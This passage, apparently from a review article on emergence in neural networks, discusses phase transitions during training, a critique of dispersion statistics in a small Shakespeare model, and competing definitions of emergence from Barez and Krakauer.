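Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. In 22 of the 26 directions they kept, at least one group had a simple grammatical description. One group contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. They chose the final labels partly by hand. They did not remove any of the directions to see whether the matching skill disappeared, so the results show which examples improved together but not how the model handles them.

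This work makes a smooth average weaker evidence that learning was gradual. However, the method needs many closely spaced checkpoints and compute-intensive calculations of curvature, and nobody has yet applied it to a large model.

### Word statistics in a small Shakespeare model

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* claims that a language model abruptly reorganized internally, but the study measured nothing inside the network. It trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time, with five random seeds. Between epochs 230 and 250, several statistics of the generated text changed together. The average length of correctly spelled words began to climb from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, the variety of misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply, and fragments such as "y" and "yo" were replaced by "you". The ordinary loss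 curve showed no abrupt change.

The main statistic is dispersion, the variance of a set of counts divided by their mean. The study divided the text into 21-word windows and counted the correct words in each. Randomly scattered events that follow a Poisson distribution have a dispersion of 1. During training, the dispersion of correct words fell from about 1 to well below it, while that of incorrect words rose toward 1. The paper interprets this as a shift from random to structured use of words.

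Rising accuracy alone would produce the same pattern. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the dispersion is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises from 10% to 90%, the dispersion falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones, without any new structure. Another of the paper's measures, the distance between the counts and a Poisson distribution, also depends on p, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

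The continuous statistics may also have an all-or-nothing rule built in, because a word counts as correct only if every letter is right. The model normally wrote the most probable character. If the probability of "o" after "y" rose from 49% to 51% and overtook the alternative, a tiny change in the model would switch the output to "o". This would explain why the loss stayed smooth.

To test whether the model really reorganized internally, researchers could measure the probability of "o" after "y" at each checkpoint and look for an abrupt change in attention patterns or internal representations between epochs 230 and 250. They could then block that change during training and see whether longer words still appeared. The paper leaves the link to internal changes open, and proposes looking for it and repeating the study with other model sizes, datasets and architectures.

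### From training time to model size

All these experiments followed models through training, while the 2022 definition of emergence compares models of different sizes. A transition during training can create a jump in performance between sizes even if every size can learn the skill. Suppose networks of four increasing sizes learn a circuit after 40,000, 30,000, 15,000 and 8,000 epochs. A developer who stops every run at 20,000 epochs will see the two smaller networks fail and the two larger ones succeed. The Pythia experiments give some reason to expect this pattern, because the larger models learned to copy earlier on average.

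Barez and colleagues describe a theory that covers both cases. It assumes that a model learns many separate units of skill, each abruptly. Because some units are useful much more often than others, the model learns them at different points in training or at different model sizes. Their combined effect on the loss is therefore smooth. A benchmark that depends on a single unit could then jump while the overall loss declines steadily.

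To show that larger models use a different method, researchers would have to find a component in several large models that is missing from small ones, even after the small ones have trained for longer. Removing it should also destroy the ability in the large models. Proving that a component is missing is hard because the same algorithm can move to different parts of a network. Barez and colleagues note that this happens even within one training run, and that a tool built to detect a feature at one checkpoint works less well at another. Researchers can compare two models of the same size by measuring the loss along a straight line between their parameters, but models of different sizes have no such line between them. A region of high loss along the line suggests different mechanisms, although its absence doesn't prove that the mechanisms are the same.

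### Whether emergence requires a new internal description

Krakauer and colleagues base their stricter use of the word "emergence" on physics, where engineers can predict how a fluid flows from quantities such as pressure and total mass without following individual molecules. For a network to show emergence in this sense, a few internal quantities would have to predict what it does without the details of its weights. They don't require the change to be abrupt, and they don't consider it emergence when a program suddenly improves because someone added the last part it needed to work.

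They regard the BERT study as a candidate because a simple grammatical structure formed as the loss dropped. They are less sure about OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. Another study described that representation as a large collection of heuristics, like those found in arithmetic circuits, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves.

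The modular-addition network seems to meet the requirement for a short description, since five frequencies and some trigonometry replace thousands of separate answers. But it trained only on modular addition, and Krakauer and colleagues are reluctant to call a property emergent if extensive training has in effect programmed it. The same objection applies to language models, whose training text already contains a lot of arithmetic, grammar and reasoning. On this view, researchers would need to know what the text contains before judging how surprising an ability is.

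A forecaster or safety tester can reasonably reject this definition. If a model can break into a company's network, the danger is the same whether it uses one procedure or many heuristics. Forecasts of success rates from repeated sampling don't require knowledge of the mechanism, and neither does a direct test of a finished model. Wei's argument that only the right answer matters for abilities like arithmetic also treats behavior as sufficient.

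The case for internal evidence is stronger for predicting what a model will do after further training or on unfamiliar tasks. In the modular-addition network, test loss did not reveal the circuit for thousands of epochs. Barez and colleagues argue that testing the behavior of intermediate checkpoints therefore offers limited assurance about the final model. An internal measure could in principle give an earlier warning, but so far researchers have mostly found such measures after the jump in performance, and in small networks.

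Barez and colleagues say it is still unclear which sudden changes in behavior reflect real changes in mechanism, when mechanistic understanding is necessary, and whether the methods can scale to larger models. Even a successful intervention can mislead, because changing an internal representation may affect several features at once or produce the expected behavior through an unintended mechanism.
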